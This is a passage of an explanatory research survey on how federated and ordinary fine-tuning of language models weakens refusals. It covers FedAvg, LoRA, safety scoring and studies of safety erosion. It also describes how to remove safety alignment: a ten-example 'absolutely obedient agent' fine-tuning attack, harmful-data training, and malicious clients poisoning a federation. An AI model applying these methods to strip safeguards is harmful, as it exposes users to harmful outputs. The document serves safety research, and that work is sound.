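# Loss of safety alignment when benign clients fine-tune a language model by federated learning

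## How federated fine-tuning works and how a model's safety is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many separate clients without the clients sharing that data. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed model to a server, which combines the copies into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type would improve a keyboard's predictions but includes passwords and private messages. Researchers have since used federated learning to fine-tune large language models, which means training an existing model further. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFedLLM*, built an open framework for this and gave medical and financial records as examples of data that many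 organisations hold but cannot pool.

Before releasing a language model, developers usually train it to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning can make the model less likely to decline them, sometimes even when the new data is harmless. Honest clients in a federation may therefore end up with a shared model that refuses fewer harmful requests than the one they started from.

### One round

Federated fine-tuning works in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current shared model to some of the clients, often chosen at random. Each of these clients trains the model on local data for a set number of steps and sends back the result. The server averages the results to get the shared model for the next round.

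In a typical experiment, from *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024), ten clients each held 500 examples, and three of them took part in each of 100 rounds. A participating client trained for ten steps on batches of 16, or 160 examples per round, before sending back its update. Over the whole run, an average client took part in about 30 rounds and trained on each of its examples nine or ten times.

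What travels between client and server is usually much smaller than the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, the client trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1/64 as many. Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the product $BA$ is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. $W_0$ keeps the effects of earlier safety training throughout, and subtracting $BA$ from the sum $W_0 + BA$ recovers the original model. However, users interact with the model that uses the sum, so keeping $W_0$ unchanged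 does not guarantee safe behavior.

### FedAvg

The standard rule for combining client models is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. With $\theta_k$ for the model that client $k$ sends back and $n_k$ for the number of examples it holds, the new shared model is

$$\theta^{\text{new}} = \sum_k p_k\,\theta_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_i n_i}$$

where both sums run over the clients in that round. One can write the same rule in terms of updates. A client's update is the difference between the model it received and the model it has after training, and the server adds the weighted average of the updates to the old shared model.

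Take three clients with 600, 300 and 100 examples, and follow a single parameter that stands at 0.50 when the round begins.

| Client | Examples | Weight | Value after training | Update | Weighted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| C | 100 | 0.1 | 1.00 | +0.50 | +0.05 |

The weighted updates add up to +0.08, so the next round starts from 0.58. Client C moved the parameter five times as far as client A and still had slightly less influence on the result. Where all clients hold equally many examples, as in the experiment with 500 each, the rule reduces to a plain mean, which is how Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, write it. In either form the weights depend on the amount of data and on nothing else. A client whose training happened to damage refusals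 counts for as much as one of equal size whose training left them alone. (The server may not even be able to tell the two apart: under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, it sees only the sum of the updates.)

In every round of FedAvg, the clients start from the same model because averaging their parameters may not work otherwise. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small networks for recognising handwritten digits. Averaging the networks gave a bad model when they started from different random values, but when they started from the same values and then trained on different data, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone.

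LoRA complicates the averaging. A client's change to the model is the product $BA$, but the simplest systems average the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately and then multiply the averages. FedIT, the method of *Towards Building the Federated GPT* (2023), works this way, according to *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026). If each matrix were a single number, one client might end with $B = 2$ and $A = 1$, and another, equally weighted client with $B = 1$ and $A = 2$. Both clients have changed the model by 2, so the average change should also be 2. But the server averages $B$ to 1.5 and $A$ to 1.5, and their product is 2.25.

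*FedFit* (2026) states that the average of the products $BA$ generally differs from the product of the averages, and *CFLoRA* (2026) adds that this error compounds over successive rounds and hurts convergence. The error also grows as the clients' data become less alike. Freezing $A$ at its starting value and training only $B$ avoids it, because the two quantities are then equal. In many LoRA experiments, therefore, the server computes only roughly the average of the clients' updates, but none of this establishes that the error makes a model less safe.

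### Refusals and the clients' data

Safety alignment is training that makes a model decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. For example, an aligned model declines to write a text message that would trick an elderly man into revealing his bank password, but it helps a user who asks how to reset his own password. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) names the two usual methods. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer.

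Clients in a federation mostly do instruction tuning too, but with other aims. For a request $x$ with reference answer $y$, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_j \log p\,(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

which means that it raises the probability of each word of the answer, given the request and the words before it. In the OpenFedLLM paper Ye and colleagues illustrate such a pair with a question about the full name of ICML, an AI conference, and the answer "International Conference on Machine Learning". If all of a client's pairs look like this one, refusal never enters the calculation. The loss contains no penalty for losing it and no reward for keeping it.

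A benign client trains as instructed, on data that contains no harmful answers, and does not want to weaken the model's safety. A malicious client deliberately trains on harmful answers or sends manipulated updates. In their study of attacks, Ye and colleagues sort the data into three kinds: normal pairs (an ordinary request with a helpful answer), aligned pairs (a harmful request with a safe answer) and unaligned pairs (a harmful request with a harmful answer). In their ideal, safe federation, every client's data is normal or aligned, so a dataset of only normal pairs qualifies. A clinic whose 500 examples are all requests to shorten a discharge letter is therefore fully benign, even though its data contains no refusals. Narrow datasets like this are a standard assumption in the field. In *Towards Building the Federated GPT*, for example, each client holds only some of the task categories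 of a public instruction dataset.

(The attack study also uses "aligned" more loosely, for normal and aligned pairs together, so its remark that benign clients hold aligned data doesn't imply that all of them hold refusals.)

*FedDetox* (2026) considers clients who mean no harm but whose private data contains toxic text, such as angry emails, and treats the result as unintended data poisoning. Such clients are honest but not benign in the sense above. If a model trained in this kind of federation stops refusing harmful requests, the toxic text is the likely cause, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of harmless data.

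### Scoring the answers

To measure safety, researchers give the model a fixed set of harmful requests and judge its answers. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the model answers harmfully, so lower is safer. The name comes from research on adversarial prompts, but in a federation of benign clients there may be no attack, and the rate may only measure how the model answers plainly worded harmful requests. Other papers report a safety rate, where higher is safer. *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a large safety benchmark, defines the attack success rate as one minus the safety rate.

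AdvBench is one of two request sets that recur in this research. It comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which describes 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions and counts any attempt to comply as a success for the attacker. The version in common use has 520 instructions. The scores in the attack study by Ye and colleagues are consistent with that number (82.88% is 431 answers out of 520), so one answer changes a score by about 0.2 percentage points.

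Qi and colleagues built the other set, now known as HEx-PHI, from the uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. It has 330 instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories. They had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 and reported the share of answers that scored 5 as the harmfulness rate. This threshold is strict, because an answer that contains explicitly prohibited material but does not fully serve the user's purpose scores 4 and is not counted.

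Federated studies often judge AdvBench answers with two scores, and on both a higher score means safer answers. The Rule score is the share of answers in which a program finds a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". The MD-Judge score is the share that a classifier model, MD-Judge, labels safe. Li and colleagues made MD-Judge by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a small open model, on questions paired with safe and unsafe answers. The classifier takes both the request and the answer as input.

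Phrase matching and a GPT-4 judge can disagree about the same answer. Qi and colleagues asked a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism. The model produced an article with the right headings but concluded that no strong evidence supports such a link. The phrase match counted the article as harmful because it contained no refusal phrase, while the judge gave it a 1, the safest grade. The two methods disagreed in the same way when the model was asked for a forum post promoting a "secret" betting strategy and wrote about responsible gambling instead. Phrase matching makes the opposite error when a model apologises, adds a warning and then supplies what the user wanted, because it counts the apology as a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) calls this "safety-washed compliance" and instructs its judge to count it as compliance.

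How bad phrase matching is depends a good deal on the test:

- On answers to 450 prompts, a mix of unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it agreed with human labels 90.0% of the time, against 96.3% for a classifier called WildGuard.
- On 200 answers from 32 models, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) found that it missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language.
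- Li and colleagues, who tested for unsafe content and not for refusal, report an F1 score of 0.058 for keywords and 0.818 for MD-Judge on their basic test set. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a method finds most of its targets with few false alarms.)

The last comparison is harsher partly because it measures something different. A safe answer does not have to be a refusal, as the vaccine article shows.

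Classifiers also make mistakes. MD-Judge was 83.72% accurate on HarmBench, a benchmark outside its training data. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judge models from different families and found that they largely agreed on how often models refuse harmless requests but differed substantially on how often models comply with harmful ones, which is the measure that matters here.

No fixed correction converts a Rule score, which is based on matching refusal phrases, into an MD-Judge score. In one benign federation of Ye and colleagues, the Rule score was 82.88% and the MD-Judge score was 66.15%, so at least 87 of the 520 answers contained a refusal phrase but were classified as unsafe by MD-Judge. The gap can also change direction. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless instruction data for one pass, phrase matching flagged 44.55% of answers and GPT-4,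 used as a judge, flagged 31.80%. When they trained the model on ten harmful examples instead, phrase matching flagged 76.97% and GPT-4 flagged 88.80%. A drop measured with one judge is therefore informative, but comparing a Rule score from one paper with an MD-Judge score from another is not.

Studies also report helpfulness, because a model that refused every request would score perfectly on all of these tests but be useless. They most often use MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on tasks such as writing, reasoning and coding. A strong model grades the answers from 1 to 10. Ye and colleagues use only the first question of each two-part conversation and call the result MT-1. MT-Bench measures general declines in quality, but it is not designed to show whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, which requires a separate test.

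### Losing safety and never acquiring it

A poor safety score after federated training has two quite different possible histories. The model may have refused harmful requests at the start and stopped doing so, which is safety erosion. Or it may never have refused them. Oh and Bui build the comparison into their definition: alignment erodes when the trained model complies less well with a behavioural constraint than the model before training did. In symbols, with $S_0$ for the safety rate before the first round and $S_T$ for the rate after round $T$, on the same requests and with the same judge,

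$$\text{erosion} = S_0 - S_T$$

A final rate of 80% is a serious loss if the model started at 99%, but a large gain if it started at 20%.

Meta released Llama 2 in both pretrained and chat versions. Llama-2-7B-Chat has been through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on safety data, and when Qi and colleagues tested it before fine-tuning it themselves, its harmfulness rate was 0.3% or less under most of the prompts they used. The pretrained Llama-2-7B has learned to continue text but has not been trained to refuse. Ye and colleagues started their federations from the pretrained model, so their clients had to teach it to follow instructions and to refuse at the same time, using whatever refusals their data included. The main benign datasets in the study, LMSYS-Chat and WildChat, are logs of real conversations with chatbots, and the paper cites both as examples of data that can teach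 safety. The resulting score therefore measures how much safety a model picked up from benign clients, not how much an aligned model would have lost. The study's headline comparison, between federations with and without malicious clients, measures how much less safety the model acquires when some of the clients are attacking.

Models labeled "chat" or "instruct" can also differ widely in safety before federated fine-tuning begins. On the basic question set of SALAD-Bench, Li and colleagues measured a safety rate of 96.51% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 54.13% for the first instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. Mistral's rate had much less room to fall, so an experiment that starts from it needs to measure that model's $S_0$ before claiming that fine-tuning eroded safety.

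Whether a model was already aligned also matters when judging remedies. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers made Llama-1, a model without prior alignment, safer by mixing harmful requests and refusals into its fine-tuning data. Those examples taught Llama-1 safe behavior it lacked, whereas in an aligned model they would have to preserve safe behavior it already has. When Qi and colleagues tried the same mixture on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an aligned model, it helped but did not restore the model's original level of safety.

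## The view that harmless training data is enough to weaken refusals

The evidence that harmless data can weaken refusals comes from experiments in which one party fine-tunes one model on one dataset, with no rounds of averaging across clients. These experiments are therefore evidence about what can happen during one client's local training, but only indirect evidence about the aggregated model.

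### The first measurements

The standard reference is still the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues. They fine-tuned two aligned models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also connected Llama-2 to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. Each model was trained for one pass over the data. They measured each model's harmfulness rate on the 330 harmful requests of HEx-PHI before and after training, using the same system prompt both times so that a change of prompt could not explain the difference.

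| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After Llama-2 was fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, the number of requests it gave a fully harmful answer to rose from 1 to 53. Training on 100 harmful examples did far more damage, raising the rate of fully harmful answers to 80.0% for Llama-2 and 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

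After fine-tuning on harmless data, both models complied more often with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with other harmful requests, whichever dataset was used. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these categories less well, or that the pretraining text was skewed. They also offer two possible causes for the overall loss of safety, without testing either. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else (catastrophic forgetting), or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict.

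### A hundred examples

Alpaca has about 50,000 examples, but far fewer can be enough to weaken refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. They used three versions of each model: the developer's release, one with extra training on 256 safety examples, and one with extra training on roughly 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Both versions with extra training had an attack success rate of 0% on HEx-PHI before they were fine-tuned on Alpaca. GPT-4o mini judged the answers, and each figure is an average over two runs.

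| Model | Version | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | As released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
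| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, every version lost most of its refusals after only 25 steps (five passes in batches of 20). A hundred examples from Dolly gave similar results, with rates between 64.5% and 79.6%. The method of safety training also made little difference. A Llama model aligned by direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, went from 0% to 67.0% after 100 examples. It reached 67.9% with 5,000 examples, so nearly all of the damage came from the first 100.

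These headline figures need care because the training damaged more than refusals. On MMLU, an exam of four-option questions, the released Llama model dropped from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, but 28% is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody would deploy a model that scored so low. Qwen kept much more of its ability, falling from 74.3% to 69.7% after 100 examples, and its attack success rate still rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

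The LoRA columns are closer to federated practice, since most federated fine-tuning of language models uses LoRA. With 100 examples, LoRA did little harm in most cases, and both released models became slightly safer. With 5,000 examples, the released Llama model's attack success rate rose to 44.8%, while its MMLU score only fell to 65.3%. This is arguably the study's best evidence for the view, despite the less dramatic number, because the model still worked and complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. The released Qwen model's attack success rate barely changed.

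### The first words of an answer

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals even though refusals play no part in the training loss. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

The simplest explanation is that safety training mainly affects how an answer begins. Because each word depends on those before it, a model that opens with "I'm sorry" usually goes on to refuse, and one that opens with "Step 1" usually complies. If safety training mostly changed the odds of these openings, later training would only have to change them back to weaken refusals. Ordinary instruction data could do this without any harmful content, because its answers start by helping. For example, the answer to a request for three cat names begins with a name, not an apology.

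One of the attacks by Qi and colleagues fits this explanation. They wrote ten examples without any toxic content, in which the model either declared itself an "absolutely obedient agent" or answered a harmless request after a fixed, eager opening. Training Llama-2 on these examples for five passes raised its harmfulness rate from 0% to 72.1%. But the examples also gave the model a new identity, and the test prompts addressed it by its new name, so the opening words may have been only part of the cause.

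In a more direct test, Guo and colleagues took Llama models that had lost their refusals after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples and forced each answer to begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Without further training, the attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's knowledge of what is harmful in place but disrupts "routing", the step that turns this knowledge into a refusal.

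The prefix test shows that the opening words have a large effect on the rest of the answer, but it cannot by itself establish the argument's second claim, that the model still recognises the request as harmful. Even a model without safety training would tend to follow an apology with a refusal, because its training text contains many examples of this.

Guo and colleagues also decoded the model's internal state after each layer as it chose its first word, and compared the scores of refusal words and compliance words. In the aligned model, refusal words scored higher by the last layers. After the harmless fine-tuning, refusal words' scores still rose from layer to layer, but compliance words' scores rose earlier and ended higher. This is better evidence that some of the safety training survives.

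They then copied the aligned model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had lost. The model computes its next word directly from the final-layer state, so replacing this state should bring back the aligned model's choice wherever in the network the damage occurred. The experiment therefore doesn't prove their conclusion that the final layer causes the failure.

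The speed of recovery is more informative. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless ones, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. The exams that Guo and colleagues used to check general ability would not show whether the repaired model refuses too much. Still, a model would probably need more examples to learn to refuse from scratch, which suggests that the harmless training had not erased the ability. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape for harmful content, and similarly infers that fine-tuning moves safe behaviour to less influential parts of the model instead of erasing it.

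### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

Another explanation is based on each training example's gradient, the direction of weight change that most quickly makes the reference answer more probable. Training on an example moves the weights in that direction. If some harmless examples have gradients similar to those of harmful examples, training on them will have some of the same effects. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes the related claim that the directions that improve task performance conflict with those that preserve safety, and tracks this conflict during fine-tuning.

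If the prediction is right, a model should stay safe when fine-tuned on harmless examples whose gradients least resemble those of harmful ones. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched the gradient of an explicitly harmful dataset, then trained the model on the 100 that matched least.

| Version | 100 random examples | 100 examples least like harmful data |
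|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% |

The selection lowered the attack success rate, by almost 29 percentage points in one case, but the rate still exceeded 52% in all three cases. A different published method for identifying risky examples gave rates between 61.8% and 70.6% for the 100 examples it rated safest. For the version with 10,000 safety examples, the result was worse than with random selection. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflicting gradients increase the loss of safety alignment but are not necessary for it.

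Benign examples can make a model more harmful when their gradients resemble those of harmful data. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), training on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the average harmfulness of LLaMA-3.2-3B from 1.11 to 1.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. Training on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients best matched harmful data raised it to 3.70, slightly more than training on a set of bad medical advice did (3.65). With LoRA, the same selected examples raised it only to 1.18.

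This makes it hard to say what a "harmless" dataset is. A person reading the 100 most damaging Alpaca examples would find nothing wrong with them, and a toxicity filter wouldn't flag them. Two clients whose data looks equally harmless may therefore send the server updates that do quite different amounts of damage.

### Distance from the aligned model

It is also possible that a model loses its refusals once its weights have moved far enough, almost regardless of direction. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested this without training data by adding random noise to the weights of an aligned model and measuring both its safety and the quality of its ordinary answers. As they increased the noise, safety failed first. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the model's safe behaviour had disappeared, while the quality of its answers was declining only slowly.

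They also found that fine-tuned models further from the original tended to have higher attack success rates. Averaging the fine-tuned weights equally with the original ones brought the rate below 3%. They interpret this using an idea from earlier work, the "safety basin", which is a region around the aligned model within which refusals survive. In this account, the corresponding region for ordinary tasks is wider, so a model can leave the safety basin and still perform well on ordinary tasks.

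The noise experiment is a useful control because noise has no content, so a model need not learn anything about obedience or harmful topics before it stops refusing. The experiment does not show that fine-tuning works the same way, since noise disturbs every weight at once and fine-tuning moves the weights in a pattern that depends on the data. Guo and colleagues found that the choice of 100 examples changed the damage even when the number of training steps was the same, which shows that this pattern has some influence.

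### The curvature argument

Springer and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, even though a random change to the weights should have little effect on them. Suppose that refusals depend on 1,000 of the 3 billion directions in which a small model's weights can move. A random change would then put, on average, about one three-millionth of its squared length into those directions. Springer and colleagues prove a version of this result but argue that it does not apply to fine-tuning, because training follows a curved path through the space of weights.

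They define the loss of alignment, $\Delta u$, as the drop in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights of the aligned model,

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's answers react to a small step in each direction. They then assume three things about the model and the task:

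- Only a few directions matter for alignment, and in each of these the curvature (the reaction that $F$ measures) is at least $\lambda$.
- At the start of training, the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in these sensitive directions.
- As training proceeds, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions, with a strength of at least $\gamma$.

From this they derive their central formula,

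$$\Delta u = \Omega(\lambda\gamma^2 t^4)$$

where $t$ is training time and $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times".

A model with two weights is enough to see where the fourth power comes from. Let $x$ be a weight that has no effect on refusals and $y$ one that does, so that the loss of alignment is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$. Let the fine-tuning loss be $-x + \gamma xy$, and let training start at $x = y = 0$. At that point the loss has a slope only along $x$, and anyone who checked the first step would conclude that refusals are safe. Training then increases $x$ at a speed of about 1, so $x \approx t$. But the slope along $y$ is $\gamma x$, which is no longer zero once $x$ has moved. So $y$ starts to drift and reaches about $-\gamma t^2/2$, and the loss of alignment is

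$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda\gamma^2t^4}{8}$$

Training for twice as long multiplies the loss of safety alignment by 16. The loss is tiny at first and then grows quickly, which may be why refusals can seem to fail all at once.

(In the formal statement of the third condition, $\gamma$ already includes the curvature, which makes the separate $\lambda$ redundant. The example uses the plainer meaning from the paper's informal statement.)

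If the argument is right, a defence that keeps only the first updates away from the sensitive directions will fail later, when the training path bends toward them. The argument would also help explain why Guo and colleagues could not make training safe by choosing examples with low conflict, because a ranking made before training cannot account for how the gradients will change direction.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Springer and colleagues assume that the starting model is perfectly aligned, meaning its answers follow the ideal distribution exactly, although they state that weaker local conditions would do. They also treat training as a smooth, continuous descent, whereas real training takes discrete steps on random batches. The formula covers only the early part of training. Even there, any small initial component of the gradient in the sensitive directions will dominate until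 the bending overtakes it. The quadratic approximation has an error of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so the fourth-power result also requires this error to stay negligible along the path. $\Delta u$ measures log-probabilities, so the formula does not predict an attack success rate.

The assumption about turning gradients matters most. In the two-weight example, setting $\gamma$ to zero removes all the damage. Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable", but they prove this only for tasks with a positive $\gamma$. They did not measure $\gamma$ for any real task because that would take too much computation.

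The main experiments test other parts of the theory. Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B were fine-tuned on several small datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the models' answers to the 520 AdvBench requests from 1 (safe) to 5. The results for harmless data varied widely.

| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
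| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school maths problems (GSM8K) | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred maths problems weakened Qwen's safety alignment more than anything else in the table. With LoRA, the same problems had no measurable effect on LLaMA's alignment. Two LLaMA harmfulness scores fell from 1.11 to 1.10, contrary to the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

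Springer and colleagues confirmed that the Fisher matrix has a few dominant directions. They also computed an overlap score, which measures how much a model's total weight change lies along the sensitive directions. The score mostly separated dangerous datasets from safe ones when they trained all the weights, but it showed no clear relationship to harmfulness when they used LoRA. These experiments make it plausible that sensitive directions exist and matter, but they do not track the loss over training time, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

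Guo and colleagues also found that a few directions dominate, but their measurements complicate Springer and colleagues' theory that aligned models are fragile because the curvature in the sensitive directions is high. The curvature fell by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers after safety training. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in one part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 for a science-question task.

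They treat this increase in curvature as the mechanism of the failure, but it could also be a symptom. They estimated curvature from the gradients of refusal answers, which are small whenever the model already gives a refusal a probability close to 1. Safety training raises that probability and harmless fine-tuning lowers it. The measured curvature would therefore tend to fall during safety training and rise during harmless fine-tuning, whatever the underlying cause of the failure.

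### The objection that the training settings are to blame

Kim and colleagues dispute this view, arguing that badly chosen training settings cause most of the loss of safety and that harmless data is much less dangerous than earlier work suggests. These settings are the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each step, and the batch size, the number of examples averaged over before each step. They also varied gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into one step and so works like a larger batch.

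They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca. With the default settings, keyword matching classified 15.96% of answers to the AdvBench requests as harmful after Dolly and 18.46% after Alpaca. The best settings they found lowered these figures to 4.62% and 8.08%, reductions of about 71% and 56%. Compared with the default settings, the best settings raised the MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 4.89 with Dolly and lowered it from 4.98 to 4.67 with Alpaca, so the safer model had not simply learned less. They report the same effect for Llama-3.2-1B and repeated the Dolly comparison on two other models and on harder requests.

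| Model | AdvBench, default → best | WildJailbreak, default → best | Score on harmless prompts, default → best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 15.96% → 4.62% | 57.50% → 48.85% | 80.48 → 74.76 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.46% → 13.27% | 83.10% → 66.70% | 88.57 → 80.00 |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.04% → 18.27% | 79.95% → 65.65% | 82.86 → 77.62 |

For Qwen2.5 and Phi-3, the improvement is very large on AdvBench but much smaller on WildJailbreak, whose requests hide their purpose behind role play and similar tricks. The better settings also made all three models less useful on harmless WildJailbreak prompts, so part of the gain may come from the models being more cautious in general. The comparison does not include the models' scores before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may not have caused all of the remaining 13.27% or 18.27%.

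The objection only partly explains away the 2023 results. Kim and colleagues' default used batches of 8 examples on each of two processors. Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended batch size of 128 and the same learning rate, 0.00002, and still measured harmfulness rates of 12% to 19% for Llama-2. They also noticed that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Both studies found that settings matter, but the 2023 results came from settings that most developers would consider sensible.

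The objection is stronger against Guo and colleagues, who used a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 20 when they trained all the weights. Each step was therefore larger than in Qi and colleagues' main experiments and averaged over fewer examples. Kim and colleagues found that, at this learning rate, the model becomes unsafe early and stays unsafe however long training continues. The collapse in Llama's exam scores also supports the objection. Guo and colleagues did not vary the learning rate, so their figures of 52% to 86% show only what 100 harmless examples can do under aggressive training. The objection is weaker against their LoRA results, because the Llama models kept most of their general ability and still became much less safe after 5,000 examples.

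Kim and colleagues also found that some harmless datasets do no visible damage to refusals, even in large amounts. When they trained Llama-2 on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a different harmless instruction dataset, the attack success rate was 0%. With 50,000 examples it was 0.19%, or one answer in 520. The model scored about as well on MT-Bench as it did after training on Alpaca. ORCA was more similar to safety data than Dolly and Alpaca were, but the similarity was so low (0.013 on a scale where 1 means identical) that Kim and colleagues doubt it explains the result.

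They also tried to avoid the search for good settings by keeping a running average of the model's weights during training. This brought the attack success rate after Dolly down to 2.70% without any safety data. LoRA, which also limits how far the weights can move, reached 3.72%. (Methods from continual learning, which replay or protect earlier knowledge, are among the defences that a client could apply.)

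Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive limits on how much safety a model can keep while it gains a new capability, even when the developer takes safety into account during fine-tuning. These limits depend on how similar the datasets are, how much their contexts overlap and the shape of the aligned model's loss landscape. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, since limits that depend on the data could let a model keep more safety when fine-tuned on ORCA than on Alpaca.

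The two sides disagree less than their claims suggest. Even with Kim and colleagues' best settings, Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca still gave harmful answers to 42 of 520 plainly worded requests, so harmless data can be enough to weaken refusals even when the training is careful. But the loss of refusals ranges from almost none to almost total, depending on the dataset, the model and the settings. A direct test would be to repeat Guo and colleagues' experiments with a range of learning rates and batch sizes, and to compare models that have learned the new task equally well.

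## The view that malicious clients are the main danger

Most research on the safety of federated fine-tuning is about attackers, not clients with harmless data. Its baseline is the ideal federation described by Ye and colleagues, in which every client holds normal or aligned data and the shared model should be helpful and safe. Attackers are clients that deliberately train on harmful answers. The server tries to find their updates and exclude them, or at least give them less weight. A defence succeeds if it restores the attacked model to the score of the federation without attackers.

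The focus on malicious clients is understandable, since Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples damaged its safety far more than fine-tuning it on all of Alpaca. Research on attackers doesn't rule out that benign clients can weaken refusals, but its experiments don't test for this, because they use the score reached when all clients are benign as the target.

### What three attackers in ten can do

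Ye and colleagues study malicious clients that train on harmful requests paired with harmful answers but do not tamper with their updates. The pairs come from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or MaliciousGen, a dataset the researchers generated with another language model. The benign clients train on conversations from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat.

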